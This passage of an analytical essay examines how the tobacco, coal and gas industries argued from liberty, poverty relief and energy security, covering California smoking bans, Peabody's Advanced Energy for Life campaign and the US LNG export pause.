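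### The bystander's liberty

Second-hand smoke, which other people breathe, let the industry's opponents appeal to liberty too. As early as 1973, an industry document referred to "zealots" who said that smoking "is not a personal right because it hurts others". In 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling firm, told the Tobacco Institute that the industry had survived health warnings and the loss of television advertising because these were "directed against the smoker himself". Roper called what smokers did to nonsmokers "quite a different matter". Nearly six in ten people, and nearly half of smokers, already believed that smoking endangered nonsmokers. Roper considered this the most dangerous development the industry had yet faced.

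Roper was right to worry. The smoker's case depends on John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict an adult's actions only to prevent harm to others, and that principle permits a restriction if smoke harms a waiter. An indoor ban also burdens the smoker less than smoking burdens the waiter, since the smoker can step outside for a few minutes while the waiter has to breathe the air for a whole shift. People harmed by an AI system they never used are in the same position as the waiter.

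Defenders of smoking in bars can reply that customers and staff consent by coming in, and that the owner should decide what happens on the premises. This argument is reasonable for customers who have a smoke-free bar nearby. It is much weaker for staff, who would have to change jobs and had few smoke-free places to go when nearly every bar and restaurant allowed smoking.

The industry could also dispute that second-hand smoke was harmful. Of 39 review articles that concluded it wasn't, 29 had authors with ties to tobacco companies. The companies had been able to use the liberty argument without arguing about whether cigarettes killed smokers, but for indoor smoking it worked only if they denied that cigarettes hurt anyone else.

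### California, from Berkeley to the bars

In April 1977 the Berkeley city council voted 9–0 to restrict smoking in indoor public spaces and require separate sections in restaurants. The activists behind the ordinance, led by the lawyers Paul Loveday and Peter Hanauer, then put a statewide measure, Proposition 5, on the November 1978 ballot. Polls, including the industry's own, showed that voters supported the idea by three to one.

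The tobacco companies fought the proposed smoking ban through a committee called Californians for Common Sense. Jim Stockdale of Philip Morris didn't want a contest between smokers and nonsmokers, and proposed asking people to vote against "further governmental encroachment on individual rights". Ed Grefe, a vice president at the same company, told the others "We can't win on the health question" and stopped them from putting out a brochure about it.

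The industry's pollster tested its arguments against the measure and found that only the cost to taxpayers moved voters. Support was 71 percent if the law would cost $0.5 million, 54 percent at $5 million and 41 percent at $20 million. The industry then commissioned estimates that added up to $43 million. Nearly half of this was for No Smoking signs, because the consultants had given the square root of 207.2 million as 14.4 million instead of about 14,400, which made the estimate for signs a thousand times too high. The corrected figure, $19,700, was surely too low, because their formula treated all the state's offices as one square room. Loveday and Glantz held press conferences about the error, but few reporters knew what a square root was. The companies spent $6.4 million, ten times as much as the measure's supporters, and 54 percent of voters voted no.

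After the election, 71 percent of voters still said they would support some regulation of smoking in public places. The campaign had changed the result without changing what most voters wanted, perhaps by focusing on taxes rather than liberty.

The 1980 vote complicates that explanation. Loveday and Hanauer tried again with Proposition 10, which limited government spending on signs and dropped some of the details the industry had ridiculed. This time the pollster recommended attacking the power of bureaucrats, the waste of police time, the preferential treatment of nonsmokers and the intrusion into private lives. The companies spent only $2.7 million, and the measure lost by the same margin. Perhaps the appeal to liberty worked better in 1980, or perhaps any respectable message would have won with that much more advertising behind it.

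The activists went back to city councils, whose members cared more about their neighbors' opinions than about lobbyists. By May 1983, 21 cities and counties had passed smoking ordinances. San Francisco then passed one covering workplaces, and the tobacco industry financed a committee called San Franciscans Against Government Intrusion to overturn it at the polls. The law's supporters answered with the slogan "Tell the Tobacco Industry to Butt Out of San Francisco", which portrayed the companies as the intruders. Voters narrowly kept the law.

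By 1993, local laws guaranteed a smoke-free workplace to nearly two-thirds of California's workers. The companies now wanted a weak state law that would preempt the local ones. A leaked 1991 memo described their plan for a bill that would have the "appearance" of a comprehensive scheme, and press coverage of the memo killed the bill. In 1994 the legislature instead banned smoking in most indoor workplaces. The California Restaurant Association supported the ban, partly because it feared claims from workers made ill by smoke.

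Philip Morris and the other companies responded with Proposition 188, which would have replaced local laws with a weaker state standard. Stauber reports that the group gathering signatures for it called itself Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions. The measure led at first, according to CancerNetwork, but in November 1994 got less than 30 percent of the vote, although the industry had spent $18.9 million, about 18 times as much as its opponents. Money alone therefore can't explain the earlier victories. The companies had also stopped asking Californians to defend smokers' freedom, evidently because they thought a restriction on smoking, or something that looked like one, would be more popular.

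The Christian Science Monitor's *California Living* explained that bars had a temporary exemption from the 1994 law, in the hope that ventilation would solve the problem. Ventilation didn't, and the exemption ended on January 1, 1998. California Healthline's *SMOKING LAWS* reported that fines were $100 for a first violation and up to $7,000 for repeated ones, and that critics called the ban Draconian and unenforceable. The National Smokers Alliance publicized bar owners who defied the ban.

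The ban quickly helped the people whose consent had been in doubt. Mark Eisner of the University of California studied 53 San Francisco bartenders, and two months after the ban began, 59 percent reported no coughing, wheezing or similar symptoms, according to California Healthline's *SECONDHAND SMOKE*. Even the smokers among them felt healthier. The group was small and reported its own symptoms, so the exact figure doesn't mean much. In a later survey for the state health department, about 75 percent of bar owners and employees supported the ban (California Healthline's *Most California Bar Employees, Customers Support State Smoking Ban, Report Finds*). The department wasn't neutral, since it had run anti-smoking campaigns, but bar owners had more reason than most people to dislike the ban. The 1978 measure lost even though it would only have separated smokers from nonsmokers. Twenty years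 later the state had a much stricter rule, which most bar owners and employees came to support.

### Bans on sales by year of birth

Indoor bans leave people free to smoke somewhere else. The UK has gone further with the Tobacco and Vapes Act, which became law on April 29, 2026. *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent* (Partridge, 2026), the Association of Directors of Public Health's announcement, includes a quotation about protecting young people from "ever becoming addicted to this lethal product". From January 1, 2027, UK shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after January 1, 2009, however old they get, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024). Other adults may not buy it for them either, but smoking itself remains legal.

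New Zealand passed a similar law in 2022, but a new coalition government repealed it in February 2024, before its sales ban took effect. Ministers warned of a black market and of robberies at the few shops that would still have sold tobacco. The finance minister had also said that the extra tobacco tax revenue would help pay for tax cuts. Because the government had these other motives, the repeal is weak evidence that the liberty argument persuaded anyone.

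In Britain, the smokers' group Forest, which has tobacco industry support, has argued since at least 2014 that drinkers and fast-food eaters will be next if the government doesn't respect smokers' freedoms (Torjesen, 2014, *Tobacco industry lobbyists adopt new aggressive tactics*). Philip Morris International has taken a friendlier line. In *The crucial next stage of the Tobacco and Vapes Act* (2026), Peter Nixon, who runs the company's British business, called the act "a step forward". The business also sells vapes and nicotine pouches, which adults of any age will still be able to buy.

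The liberal case against banning cigarette sales by birth date is stronger than the case against indoor bans, because it doesn't depend on ignoring bystanders. An adult who smokes alone in a garden, knowing the risk, harms nobody else directly. We let adults climb mountains and drink whiskey without asking them to prove that the pleasure is worth the danger. The British law also treats people of the same age differently. In 2049 a shop will be able to sell cigarettes to a 40-year-old born on December 31, 2008, but not to one born the next day.

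Supporters of the bans reply that hardly anyone takes up smoking as a well-informed adult. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an American advocacy group, says that 90 percent of smokers begin in their teens or earlier. Some of those are 18 or 19, but most smokers evidently started at an age when we don't trust people with many other choices, and nicotine makes it hard to quit. Mill himself thought that freedom didn't include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery. Addiction is much milder than slavery, but it too limits a person's later choices.

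Enforcing Britain's existing ban on sales to people under 18, as a liberal might propose instead, would not stop teenagers from getting cigarettes from friends who have just turned 18. The new law gradually stops those friends from buying cigarettes, and by 2037 the youngest legal buyer will be 28. That is a good reason for the law, but it doesn't apply to someone who would first try smoking at 30 with full knowledge of the risk. There are probably few such people, and they lose little compared with the deaths the law could prevent. Anyone who defends the law on that ground has to accept that it overrides some free choices for the sake of other people's health.

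## Peabody's campaign for coal as a cure for energy poverty

In February 2014 Peabody Energy, then the world's largest private-sector coal company, used the benefit argument in a campaign called Advanced Energy for Life. Peabody claimed that millions of poor people were dying for lack of modern energy and that saving them would take a lot of coal. The choice argument would have been little help to a coal company accused of warming the climate. The benefit argument is harder to dismiss when it comes from African governments, which have since made a similar case for natural gas.

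### Advanced Energy for Life

World Coal's *Peabody launches energy campaign*, which follows the company's press release, describes plans for online education, a research institute and direct approaches to governments. Peabody said that 3.5 billion people lacked adequate energy and that more than 4 million died each year as a result. Gregory Boyce, the chief executive, said the greatest crisis was "not an environmental crisis predicted by computer models" but a human one that people could solve. He said the drive to reduce coal use was "hurting people and harming the environment".

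Critics accused Peabody of knowingly endangering the poor by selling coal. Boyce's argument turned this charge against those who restricted coal. His remark about computer models was important to this reversal, because if climate change is as dangerous as scientists say, restricting coal may protect poor people too. Peabody therefore still needed some climate denial to argue that coal helped the poor.

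To illustrate the argument, Peabody ran a newspaper advertisement showing a woman cooking over an open fire, boys reading by flashlight and an elderly woman warming her hands at an electric heater. Some of the advertising appeared on the celebrity gossip site TMZ. Visitors to the website first had to agree or disagree that "Access to low-cost energy improves our lives", according to HuffPost. The statement doesn't mention coal, and hardly anyone would disagree with it.

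Peabody wanted the United States to protect existing coal plants from "regulatory overreach", and Australia to abolish its carbon tax and scale back its renewable energy targets, policies that had little to do with villages in Africa. The Environmental Protection Agency had recently proposed that new American coal plants capture some of their carbon dioxide. In August 2014 Advanced Energy for Life emailed congressional offices that worked on international issues, warning that without coal people's basic needs would go unmet. Environmental campaigners complained in HuffPost that the email didn't mention Peabody.

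Peabody was also in financial trouble. Its share price had been falling since 2011 and had dropped below $10, Grist reported, while China planned to cap its coal use and Goldman Sachs warned that most new mines for power-station coal would struggle to make money. Poor countries were among the few places where demand might still grow. But new power plants there usually need foreign loans, and the lenders were withdrawing from coal. *Peabody Energy pitches coal as the cure for Third World poverty*, a 2014 E&E News article, reported that several public lenders had tightened their rules on coal, including the World Bank, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, and the U.S. Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports. The Obama administration would support new coal plants in developing countries only "in rare circumstances".

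Peabody hired Burson-Marsteller, the public relations firm that had run the National Smokers Alliance for Philip Morris. Both campaigns presented a company's interest as the cause of a large group of ordinary people who hadn't asked the company to speak for them. Hiring the firm doesn't make Peabody's claims false.

### What the advertisement's numbers meant

Peabody's figure of 3.5 billion people without "adequate" access to energy was much larger than the usual count of people without electricity, which was about 1.3 billion at the time. The broader measure is reasonable, since a household with a single bulb is still poor in energy. But readers who saw the number beside a picture of boys with a flashlight could easily have thought that half the world had no power.

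The 4 million deaths came from household air pollution, the smoke from burning wood, dung, charcoal or coal indoors. A coal-fired power station reduces that smoke only if people are connected to the grid and can afford to cook with electricity. Many people who escape the smoke do so by switching to bottled gas, so the deaths were a better argument for stoves and gas canisters than for coal. The International Energy Agency's *Energy Access Outlook 2017* reported that about 170 million people cooked with coal itself.

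### The advertising ruling

The environmental group WWF complained about the advertisement to Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's self-regulator, which ruled on three points in August 2014.

| WWF's complaint | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calling energy poverty "the world's number one human and environmental crisis" was misleading | Not upheld | Readers would take it as Peabody's opinion |
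| The advertisement misleadingly implied that Peabody was working to solve energy poverty, and left out coal's effects on the environment | Not upheld | Peabody didn't present coal as the only solution, and opinions differed on whether cheap fossil fuels should come first |
| "Clean coal" was misleading | Upheld | Readers were likely to think the technology produced no carbon dioxide or other emissions |

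The regulator told Peabody not to run the advertisement again in the same form. Peabody said that "clean coal" was a widely accepted term for equipment that reduces sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, particulates and mercury. Such equipment makes the air safer to breathe, but it doesn't stop carbon dioxide emissions, so the term was most misleading about the harm critics accused the company of causing.

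Both sides claimed to have won, as Darby noted in *'Clean coal' advert banned by UK watchdog*. Peabody Energy's press release, *UK Advertising Standards Authority Decision Supports Open Discussion Of Coal's Vital Role* (2014), applauded the regulator for rejecting two of WWF's complaints and described the third finding as a call for "greater clarification", although that finding led to a ban. The campaigners who told Congress that the regulator had found Peabody guilty of false environmental claims left out the two rejected complaints. According to BusinessGreen, Peabody planned to keep running the advertisement with a footnote.

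The regulator treated the central claim as an opinion, which companies may publish without evidence, and didn't decide whether coal relieves energy poverty. It ruled against Peabody on the one phrase that readers would take as a fact about its product. A company can therefore avoid such rulings by arguing about priorities and saying little about what it sells.

While defending itself, Peabody also cited a report claiming that extra carbon dioxide could be good for the environment because it had increased crop yields. The company still disputed the harm, but no longer as its main argument.

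### What Peabody did for the poor

Campbell, Amos and Scarlett of the Australia Institute, a think tank often critical of the coal industry, looked for projects in which coal companies had helped people get electricity (*All talk, no action*, 2014). They searched company reports and contacted the companies and their lobby groups. Peabody had given nearly $5 million to charity in 2013, about 0.07 percent of its revenue, but they found no money, staff time or discounted fuel for any project that directly relieved energy poverty. They did find projects by other coal companies, but none used coal. Adani had put up solar street lights in rural India, and Anglo American was testing fuel cells in South African villages.

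This is embarrassing for Peabody, but it is better evidence about the company's sincerity than about whether coal reduces energy poverty. A fertilizer company can be right that fertilizer helps farmers without giving any away. A coal plant is also too large for one village, so charitable projects were always likely to use something smaller. The finding that none of the main international programs against energy poverty promoted coal is more damaging to Peabody's argument, because the people running them had no coal to sell and every reason to want whatever worked.

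Peabody's evidence of public support was also doubtful. Before the G20 summit in Brisbane in November 2014, Peabody announced that about half a million citizens of 48 countries had urged world leaders to act on energy poverty. The Sierra Club's *Is Big Coal Buying "Likes?"* pointed out that many comments on the campaign's Facebook page were hostile, and calculated that anyone could buy as many followers online for less than $6,000. Peabody called the accusation that it had bought followers "untrue and absurd", and the Sierra Club did not show that it had. But even if the followers were real, clicking on a picture of a child at a doctor's checkup is weak evidence of support for coal.

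Boyce claimed in a presentation that more energy would have helped to distribute a hypothetical Ebola vaccine. Public health experts called this "ludicrous, insulting and opportunistic", according to DeSmog's *Peabody Energy's Insincere 'Energy Poverty' Campaign Takes Major Hit* (2015). Vaccines need refrigeration, but no licensed Ebola vaccine existed at the time.

### The "energy utopia"

*Energy Utopia* (2016), a chapter by scholars of environmental communication, treats the campaign as a struggle over coal's future fought in moral terms. It argues that Peabody's vision of coal-fired electricity giving everyone the good life drew attention away from climate change and from questions of justice, such as who gets the electricity and who lives with the pollution. Markets had failed to supply half the world with affordable electricity, and Peabody presented that failure as a chance for powerful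 people to become heroes by expanding the market for coal.

The analysis explains why the images worked so well together. A woman beside a fire and a family beneath an electric light suggest that only coal separates them, although power lines, wiring and the money to pay the bill do too. It also explains why Peabody addressed world leaders rather than the people in its photographs. But the markets weren't solely to blame, since governments own most of the utilities in many of these countries. The analysis can't show whether the vision persuaded anyone.

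One small piece of evidence suggests that the campaign had limited reach. The Energy & Policy Institute, an American group that opposes the fossil fuel industry, interviewed African ministers and investors at a summit in Washington. *Peabody's Energy Poverty Campaign Versus Reality at Powering Africa Summit*, its account of the interviews, reports that many had never heard of the campaign, and that all but one, who had invested in "clean coal", saw no role for Peabody's coal in Africa. An advocacy group's conversations at a conference aren't a survey, but the indifference of these people matters because Peabody was claiming to speak for their countries.

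### What coal has done for people without electricity

About 655 million people had no electricity in 2024, down from 1.14 billion in 2010, according to *Tracking SDG7* (2026), an analysis by the international organization Sustainable Energy for All (SEforALL). Of these, 581 million, or 89 percent, live in Africa. The share of Africans with electricity has risen from 45 to 62 percent since 2010, but the population has grown so fast that the number without it has barely fallen. In sub-Saharan Africa, 83 percent of city dwellers have electricity, compared with 33 percent of rural people. The World Bank (2026) and its partner agencies reported that 2 billion people worldwide lack clean cooking fuels and that household smoke still kills about 3 million a year.

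Coal deserves much of the credit for earlier progress in access to electricity. The IEA found that nearly 1.2 billion people gained electricity between 2000 and 2016, almost all of them through a main grid. Coal generated 45 percent of the power for these new users, gas 19 percent and oil 7 percent. India connected 500 million people, with coal providing 75 percent of the power, according to Evans in *Renewables will give more people access to electricity than coal, says IEA* (2017). World Coal reported that the head of the World Coal Association quoted these figures with satisfaction, and they support the industry's account of the past. India might have managed with less coal, but solar panels were very expensive for most of that period.

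China had connected nearly everyone by 2000, so it contributed little to the later total. It is harder to say how much coal contributed to China's success, because small hydropower stations served much of the countryside. But coal generated most of China's electricity, including the power for the factories where many rural people found better-paid work. Coal also polluted the air, and a fair account of its benefits to the poor has to include the poor people killed by that pollution. The campaigners in HuffPost cite estimates that coal plants in China caused a quarter of a million premature deaths in 2011, and those in India as many as 115,000.

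In sub-Saharan Africa, by contrast, coal provided none of the new connections between 2012 and 2016, Evans reports, while renewable sources provided 70 percent. The main reason is distance from the grid. Power from a large plant is cheap if a grid already reaches the customer, but according to an analysis cited by Grist, the cost of new lines cancels that advantage once a customer is a kilometer or two from the grid. The IEA calculated that solar panels and small local grids would be the cheapest way to make three-quarters of the extra connections needed to give everyone in the region power by 2030.

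Many households near a power line also can't afford the connection fee or the wiring, and a new power plant doesn't change that. So although Peabody's argument mostly holds for how Indians got electricity, it is mostly wrong about how the people who still lack it are likely to get it.

### Peabody's bankruptcy and the lenders' decisions

Peabody filed for bankruptcy in April 2016, about two years after launching the campaign. Prices explain the bankruptcy better than any failure to persuade people. Peabody had borrowed heavily in 2011 to buy an Australian mining company when coal was near its peak price. The price of coal for steelmaking then fell by about three-quarters, and American power stations replaced much of their coal with cheap gas from fracking. Two large competitors, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, went bankrupt within months of Peabody. Even a very persuasive campaign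 couldn't have raised the price of coal enough to pay such debts. Peabody came out of bankruptcy a year later and kept mining.

Lenders' policies are a better test, because lenders were one of the campaign's intended audiences and had to decide whether to finance coal. Their policies became stricter. In 2015 the rich countries in the OECD agreed to limit export loans for coal plants. In 2017 the World Bank announced that after 2019 it would also stop financing oil and gas exploration and extraction, except for some gas projects in the poorest countries. China, by then the main foreign backer of coal plants, promised in 2021 to build no more of them abroad. There is no sign that Peabody changed the lenders' direction, though the restrictions might have come even faster without it. Falling solar prices had also given lenders a reason unrelated to the climate to refuse coal.

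Politicians who already liked coal were more receptive. Tony Abbott won Australia's 2013 election promising to abolish the carbon tax, so Peabody wasn't responsible for its repeal in July 2014. But the campaign may have given him better language for defending the decision. That October, as prime minister, he called coal "good for humanity".

### The African case for gas

African governments have made a stronger version of the argument. In 2021 Yemi Osinbajo, then Nigeria's vice president, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that bans on financing gas would trap Africans in poverty while rich countries went on burning it themselves. The following year the African Union adopted a common position that gave gas a role alongside renewable energy. Unlike Boyce, Osinbajo could say that his own citizens lacked electricity and that his government would have to answer to them. He wasn't disinterested, since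 Nigeria earns money from selling gas. But a government that weighs gas revenue against floods and droughts at home bears some of the harm as well as the benefit, unlike a company in St. Louis.

Development economists add that the official definition of access sets a very low standard. SEforALL counts a household as connected if it can run three watts for four hours a day, or about 4.4 kilowatt-hours a year, which is enough for a little light and a phone. It also cites a proposed minimum of 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year per person, with about 300 for use at home and the rest for the factories, offices and hospitals that make a country richer. On this view, lenders who celebrate solar lamps are accepting much deeper poverty in Africa than they would at home. The 1,000 figure comes from past correlations, as SEforALL points out, and efficient appliances can deliver the same services with less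 power, but a household would still need far more than 4.4 kilowatt-hours a year to be comfortable.

The economist Todd Moss, who studies African energy, has also argued that the effect on the climate would be small, and a rough calculation supports this. Sub-Saharan Africa outside South Africa generates about 250 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Tripling that entirely with gas would add 500 terawatt-hours. At about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, this would emit another 200 million tonnes a year, or roughly half a percent of the world's carbon dioxide from energy. Leaking methane would add to the warming, but it is hard to argue that Africans should go without reliable power to prevent an increase of that size.

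The best reply is that having gas doesn't mean having electricity. Nigeria has exported liquefied gas since 1999, yet about 87 million of its people have no power, more than in any other country. Caixin's *世界银行重议油气融资，钱该先投向哪里* (2026), a Chinese commentary on where the World Bank should put its money first, makes the general point that new gas fields help a country's own energy supply only if related infrastructure keeps up. Gas exports could still earn money for power lines, though Nigeria's experience isn't encouraging.

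Other critics object to how lenders divide the money. Rajneesh Bhuee argues in TRT Afrika's *From Bangkok to Antalya* that renewable energy can provide reliable power, but that gas investors get public guarantees while renewable projects in the poorest countries pay the highest interest rates. According to the article, rooftop and other local solar power produces 28 percent of Pakistan's electricity and has saved the country more than $12 billion in oil and gas imports. Such savings matter to countries with no gas of their own, which would have to import it at prices that wars can drive up.

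Defenders of gas can answer that poor countries are still not getting the clean alternative. International public finance for clean energy in the least developed countries fell 11 percent in 2024, to $3.7 billion. Rich countries that refuse on principle to lend for gas, and lend little for anything else, have left poor people without electricity.

Both sides are partly right, because they are often talking about different people. A family far from the grid will probably get power sooner and more cheaply from solar panels. A city hospital or a cement works also needs a large supply at night, and gas can be a sensible way to provide it, although batteries are becoming a serious alternative. The case for gas is strongest for bottled cooking gas, at least where electric cooking isn't practical. The IEA found that universal access to modern energy, including wide use of bottled gas for cooking,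 would slightly reduce overall greenhouse gas emissions, because burning wood and charcoal is so polluting. These needs are a weak argument for producing more gas to sell to Europe.

### Lenders and the US government since 2025

President Trump's second administration has made energy poverty part of its case for fossil fuels. In March 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary and a former fracking executive, said at the Powering Africa Summit that Western advice against developing coal was nonsense. The same month the U.S. Export-Import Bank approved a loan of about $4.7 billion for a project in Mozambique that will mainly export liquefied gas. The administration was also shutting down Power Africa, the American program for connecting Africans to electricity, which makes it hard to believe that concern for people without power was its main motive.

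The United States is the World Bank's largest shareholder, and it has used that position to attack the Bank's energy and climate policies. In June 2025 the Bank dropped its ban on financing nuclear power but couldn't agree on upstream gas. *US pushes World Bank climate target to the brink* (Schonhardt, 2026) described the White House's attacks on the Bank's target of putting 45 percent of its financing toward climate projects. The Bank let the target expire at the end of June 2026, and *World Bank Drops Climate Funding Target, Raising Fears for Africa* (allAfrica, 2026) reported warnings that Africa would get less help adapting to a warmer climate. In October the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called on the Bank to end the upstream gas ban too, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

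The Bank's leadership has become friendlier to gas. At its October meetings in Bangkok, its president, Ajay Banga, described solar and wind as "top-up energy" and defended support for midstream gas facilities, such as pipelines. The Big Shift Global's *Climate and energy crises bite in Bangkok but the World Bank stays silent* (2026), a statement by campaigners against fossil fuel finance, says that the Bank and similar lenders have put $19 billion directly into fossil fuels since the 2015 Paris climate agreement. The Bank approved $875 million for Côte d'Ivoire in July and promised technical help with the country's gas plans, according to World Oil's *World Bank supports Côte d'Ivoire gas strategy with $875 million financing* (2026). A Bank vice president described the package as an investment in young people and jobs, so not all of it should be counted as money for gas.

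These changes came more than a decade after Peabody's campaign, and they favor gas much more than coal. They also followed heavy pressure from the United States, the Bank's most powerful member, so they are poor evidence that the moral argument persuaded the lenders. The argument may have made it easier for the Bank to give in, since the Bank exists to reduce poverty and could describe a concession to Washington as help for the poor.

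African producers are no longer waiting for Washington or the World Bank to decide. The African Export-Import Bank and the African Petroleum Producers' Organisation have formally established their own lender, according to Bizcommunity's *$5bn Africa Energy Bank to fund African energy projects*. SEforALL estimates that bringing electricity to everyone by 2030 would cost about $30 billion a year. The new bank's $5 billion would cover about two months of that, even if all of it went to connecting people and none to oil and gas fields.

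## Energy security and affordability as reasons for more oil and gas

Peabody had argued that poor countries needed its coal. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, oil and gas companies could argue that rich countries needed their products as well. Russia had supplied about 40 percent of the European Union's gas, and within months of the invasion it stopped most pipeline deliveries. The European gas price rose from about €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021 to a brief peak above €300 in August 2022. Governments that had planned to use less gas were now looking for new supplies.

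The energy security argument doesn't require anyone to doubt climate science. A gas company can admit that its product does harm and still argue that a shortage, or dependence on an enemy, would do more harm sooner. It can also argue that its opponents are the reckless ones, because if people are going to burn the gas anyway, blocking a friendly supplier only helps a hostile one. The race argument for AI has the same structure, with China in Russia's place.

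The argument is weakest on timing. Gas usually crosses oceans as liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled until it turns liquid. An LNG export plant takes about four years to build and then runs for decades. A shortage this winter justifies shipping whatever existing plants can produce, but it is a poor reason to approve a new plant unless the shortage or the enemy will still be there when the plant opens.

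In 2022 the argument was largely true. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main American lobby group, says in *API on LNG Permit Pause* (2024) that American companies sent Europe more than 800 cargoes of liquefied natural gas (LNG) that year, 141 percent more than in 2021. But high prices also made the companies look greedy. President Biden called their profits a windfall of war, and Britain and the European Union imposed special taxes on those profits while accepting that they needed the industry's gas.

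### The pause on new export permits

On January 26, 2024, Biden paused decisions on new LNG exports to countries that have no free trade agreement with the United States, which include Japan and the European Union. In *Statement from President Joe Biden on Decision to Pause Pending Approvals* (2024), he called climate change "the existential threat of our time" and promised not to give in to special interests. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Temporary Pause on Pending Approvals* (2024) gave the official explanation that the government's analyses were about five years old and no longer accounted adequately for costs to American consumers or for greenhouse gas emissions.

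Under the Natural Gas Act, the Department of Energy must approve these gas exports unless it finds them inconsistent with the public interest. The dispute was therefore almost entirely about whether the benefits justified the harm, and nobody needed to prove that the gas companies had hidden anything.

The pause was narrower than the reaction to it suggested. It didn't affect existing exports or approved projects, and it exempted unanticipated and immediate national security emergencies. The White House still expected American exports to double by the end of the decade. At the end of 2023, companies had permission to export about 48 billion cubic feet a day to the countries covered by the pause, but had built or started building plants for only about 26 billion. An approved project may lack buyers while an unapproved one has them, but a lack of permits wasn't what limited American exports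 for the next few years.

The industry had objected before the announcement. The American Petroleum Institute's *Industry Groups to Administration* (2024) quotes a letter in which dozens of trade groups warned that a pause would "only bolster Russian influence", threaten American jobs and force fast-growing Asian countries to burn more coal. After Biden announced the pause, the institute's president, Mike Sommers, called it "a win for Russia" and, in Fortune (2024), a gift to Moscow. But a plant still waiting for its permit in January 2024 could hardly have shipped anything before 2028, so the pause did not help Russia that winter or the next.

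The industry's customers made a more careful case. Eurogas, which represents European gas companies, warned that prices would stay volatile for longer if new American LNG plants weren't built. An official at Japan's trade ministry expected no immediate effect on supplies but worried about delays at plants that still needed approval. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) collected both comments in its campaign against the pause. Their concern was reasonable even without an imminent shortage, because LNG buyers sign contracts years in advance.

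Affordability was a harder argument for the exporters to make, because selling gas abroad tends to raise its price at home. When an explosion closed the Freeport LNG plant in Texas in June 2022, more gas was left for Americans and the domestic price dropped sharply. The American Petroleum Institute pointed out that domestic prices fell 62 percent in 2023 while exports reached a record, but prices could fall despite the exports because other things, such as record production, mattered more that year.

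Pennsylvania produces a lot of gas, and its two Democratic senators were uneasy too, though more about jobs than about Russia. They said they would push Biden to reverse the decision if it put jobs in the state at risk. In July 2024 a federal judge in Louisiana ordered the administration to lift the pause after Republican-led states sued, but the department approved very little before Biden left office.

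### The government's study and the reversal

The department published its new analysis, *Energy, Economic, and Environmental Assessment of U.S. LNG Exports* (2024), on December 17, six weeks after Donald Trump won the election. Its researchers modeled five combinations of climate policy and technology. In each, they compared exports from existing plants and those under construction with the exports that world demand would support if there were no restrictions. Where governments added nothing to their existing climate policies, unrestricted exports reached 56 billion cubic feet a day by 2050, compared with 24 billion from the first group of plants.

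Jennifer Granholm, Biden's energy secretary, took the study as a warning. In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Energy Jennifer M. Granholm* (2024), she called business as usual "neither sustainable nor advisable". Five months later, Trump's officials cited the same study to support more exports.

| | Study's result with existing climate policies | Granholm, December 2024 | Trump's Energy Department, May 2025 |
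|---|---|---|---|
| Prices at home | Wholesale gas costs 31 percent more in 2050 | Average household pays well over $100 more a year | Enough gas to export more with little effect on prices |
| Climate | Net increase of 711 million tonnes of greenhouse gases from 2020 to 2050 | Direct emissions of 1.5 billion tonnes a year by 2050 | No discernible effect |
| Security | Gas generally follows world demand, and China becomes the largest importer | Critical for Europe so far, but China is a likely future buyer | Greater security at home and abroad |

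Both readings were selective. Granholm's climate figure counts all the emissions from producing, shipping and burning American LNG in 2050. The net increase is far smaller, because most of that gas would replace other energy, including coal. She acknowledged leaving out these market effects, but her figure still makes the exports look much worse than the net figure does. Her household figure also seems to come from the hardest-hit region rather than the whole country.

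Trump's officials could call the effect on the climate indiscernible because 711 million tonnes is only 0.05 percent of global emissions over those three decades. That amount is also slightly more than Germany emits in a year. Almost any single project looks negligible beside global emissions, so officials could use the same comparison to excuse nearly all of them.

Granholm noted that, worldwide, the additional LNG exports displaced more renewable energy than coal. Net emissions rose in every scenario in which exports rose. These findings undercut the industry's claim that LNG helps the climate by replacing coal, though the claim is true of some countries.

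The security argument was also weaker than it had been in 2022. American permits allow the gas to be sold to any country that isn't under sanctions. In 2022 and 2023, more than 63 percent of it went to Europe, but European demand has since flattened, and Chinese companies have signed contracts with several American projects. Gas sold to China can still help Europe by leaving more of other countries' gas for European buyers, but this is a less stirring reason to export than helping allies against Putin.

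The overall case for the exports is less clear-cut than either administration admitted. The department estimated that they would add $410 billion to American GDP through 2050 and do between $84 billion and $250 billion of climate damage worldwide, depending on how heavily one discounts future harm. The benefit is larger on those estimates, but the department itself cautioned that a rise in GDP doesn't necessarily make the public better off. Americans would also get most of the gain, while much of the damage would fall on people abroad who hadn't consented to it.

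The U.S. Department of Energy (2025) ended the pause on LNG export approvals on January 20, 2025, Trump's first day in office, and conditionally approved one Louisiana project within a month. In May the department announced in *DOE Finalizes 2024 LNG Export Study* (2025) that exports were in the public interest. Its reasons included energy security and the trade balance, Anchondo (2025) reported in *DOE preps export approvals as it touts LNG*.

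Trump's election is enough to explain why the pause ended after less than a year, since he had promised to end it. There is no sign that the security argument changed the minds of the people who had imposed the pause. But three senior officials said the study didn't justify going as far as blanket denials of future permits, according to an article excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *‘Unfettered’ Gas Exports Would Harm U.S. Economy, Energy Secretary Warns*.

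### The oil companies' climate targets

Meanwhile, European oil companies were weakening promises they had made when oil was cheap. In 2020 BP promised to cut its oil and gas production 40 percent by 2030. In February 2023, on the day it announced a record profit of nearly $28 billion, it reduced the target to 25 percent. Bernard Looney, then its chief executive, explained that governments wanted secure and affordable energy as well as cleaner energy. In February 2025 BP dropped the target and decided to spend more on oil and gas and much less on low-carbon energy. Looney's successor, Murray Auchincloss, said that BP had gone "too far, too fast" and promised better returns. Elliott, an activist investor, had recently bought a large stake in the company.

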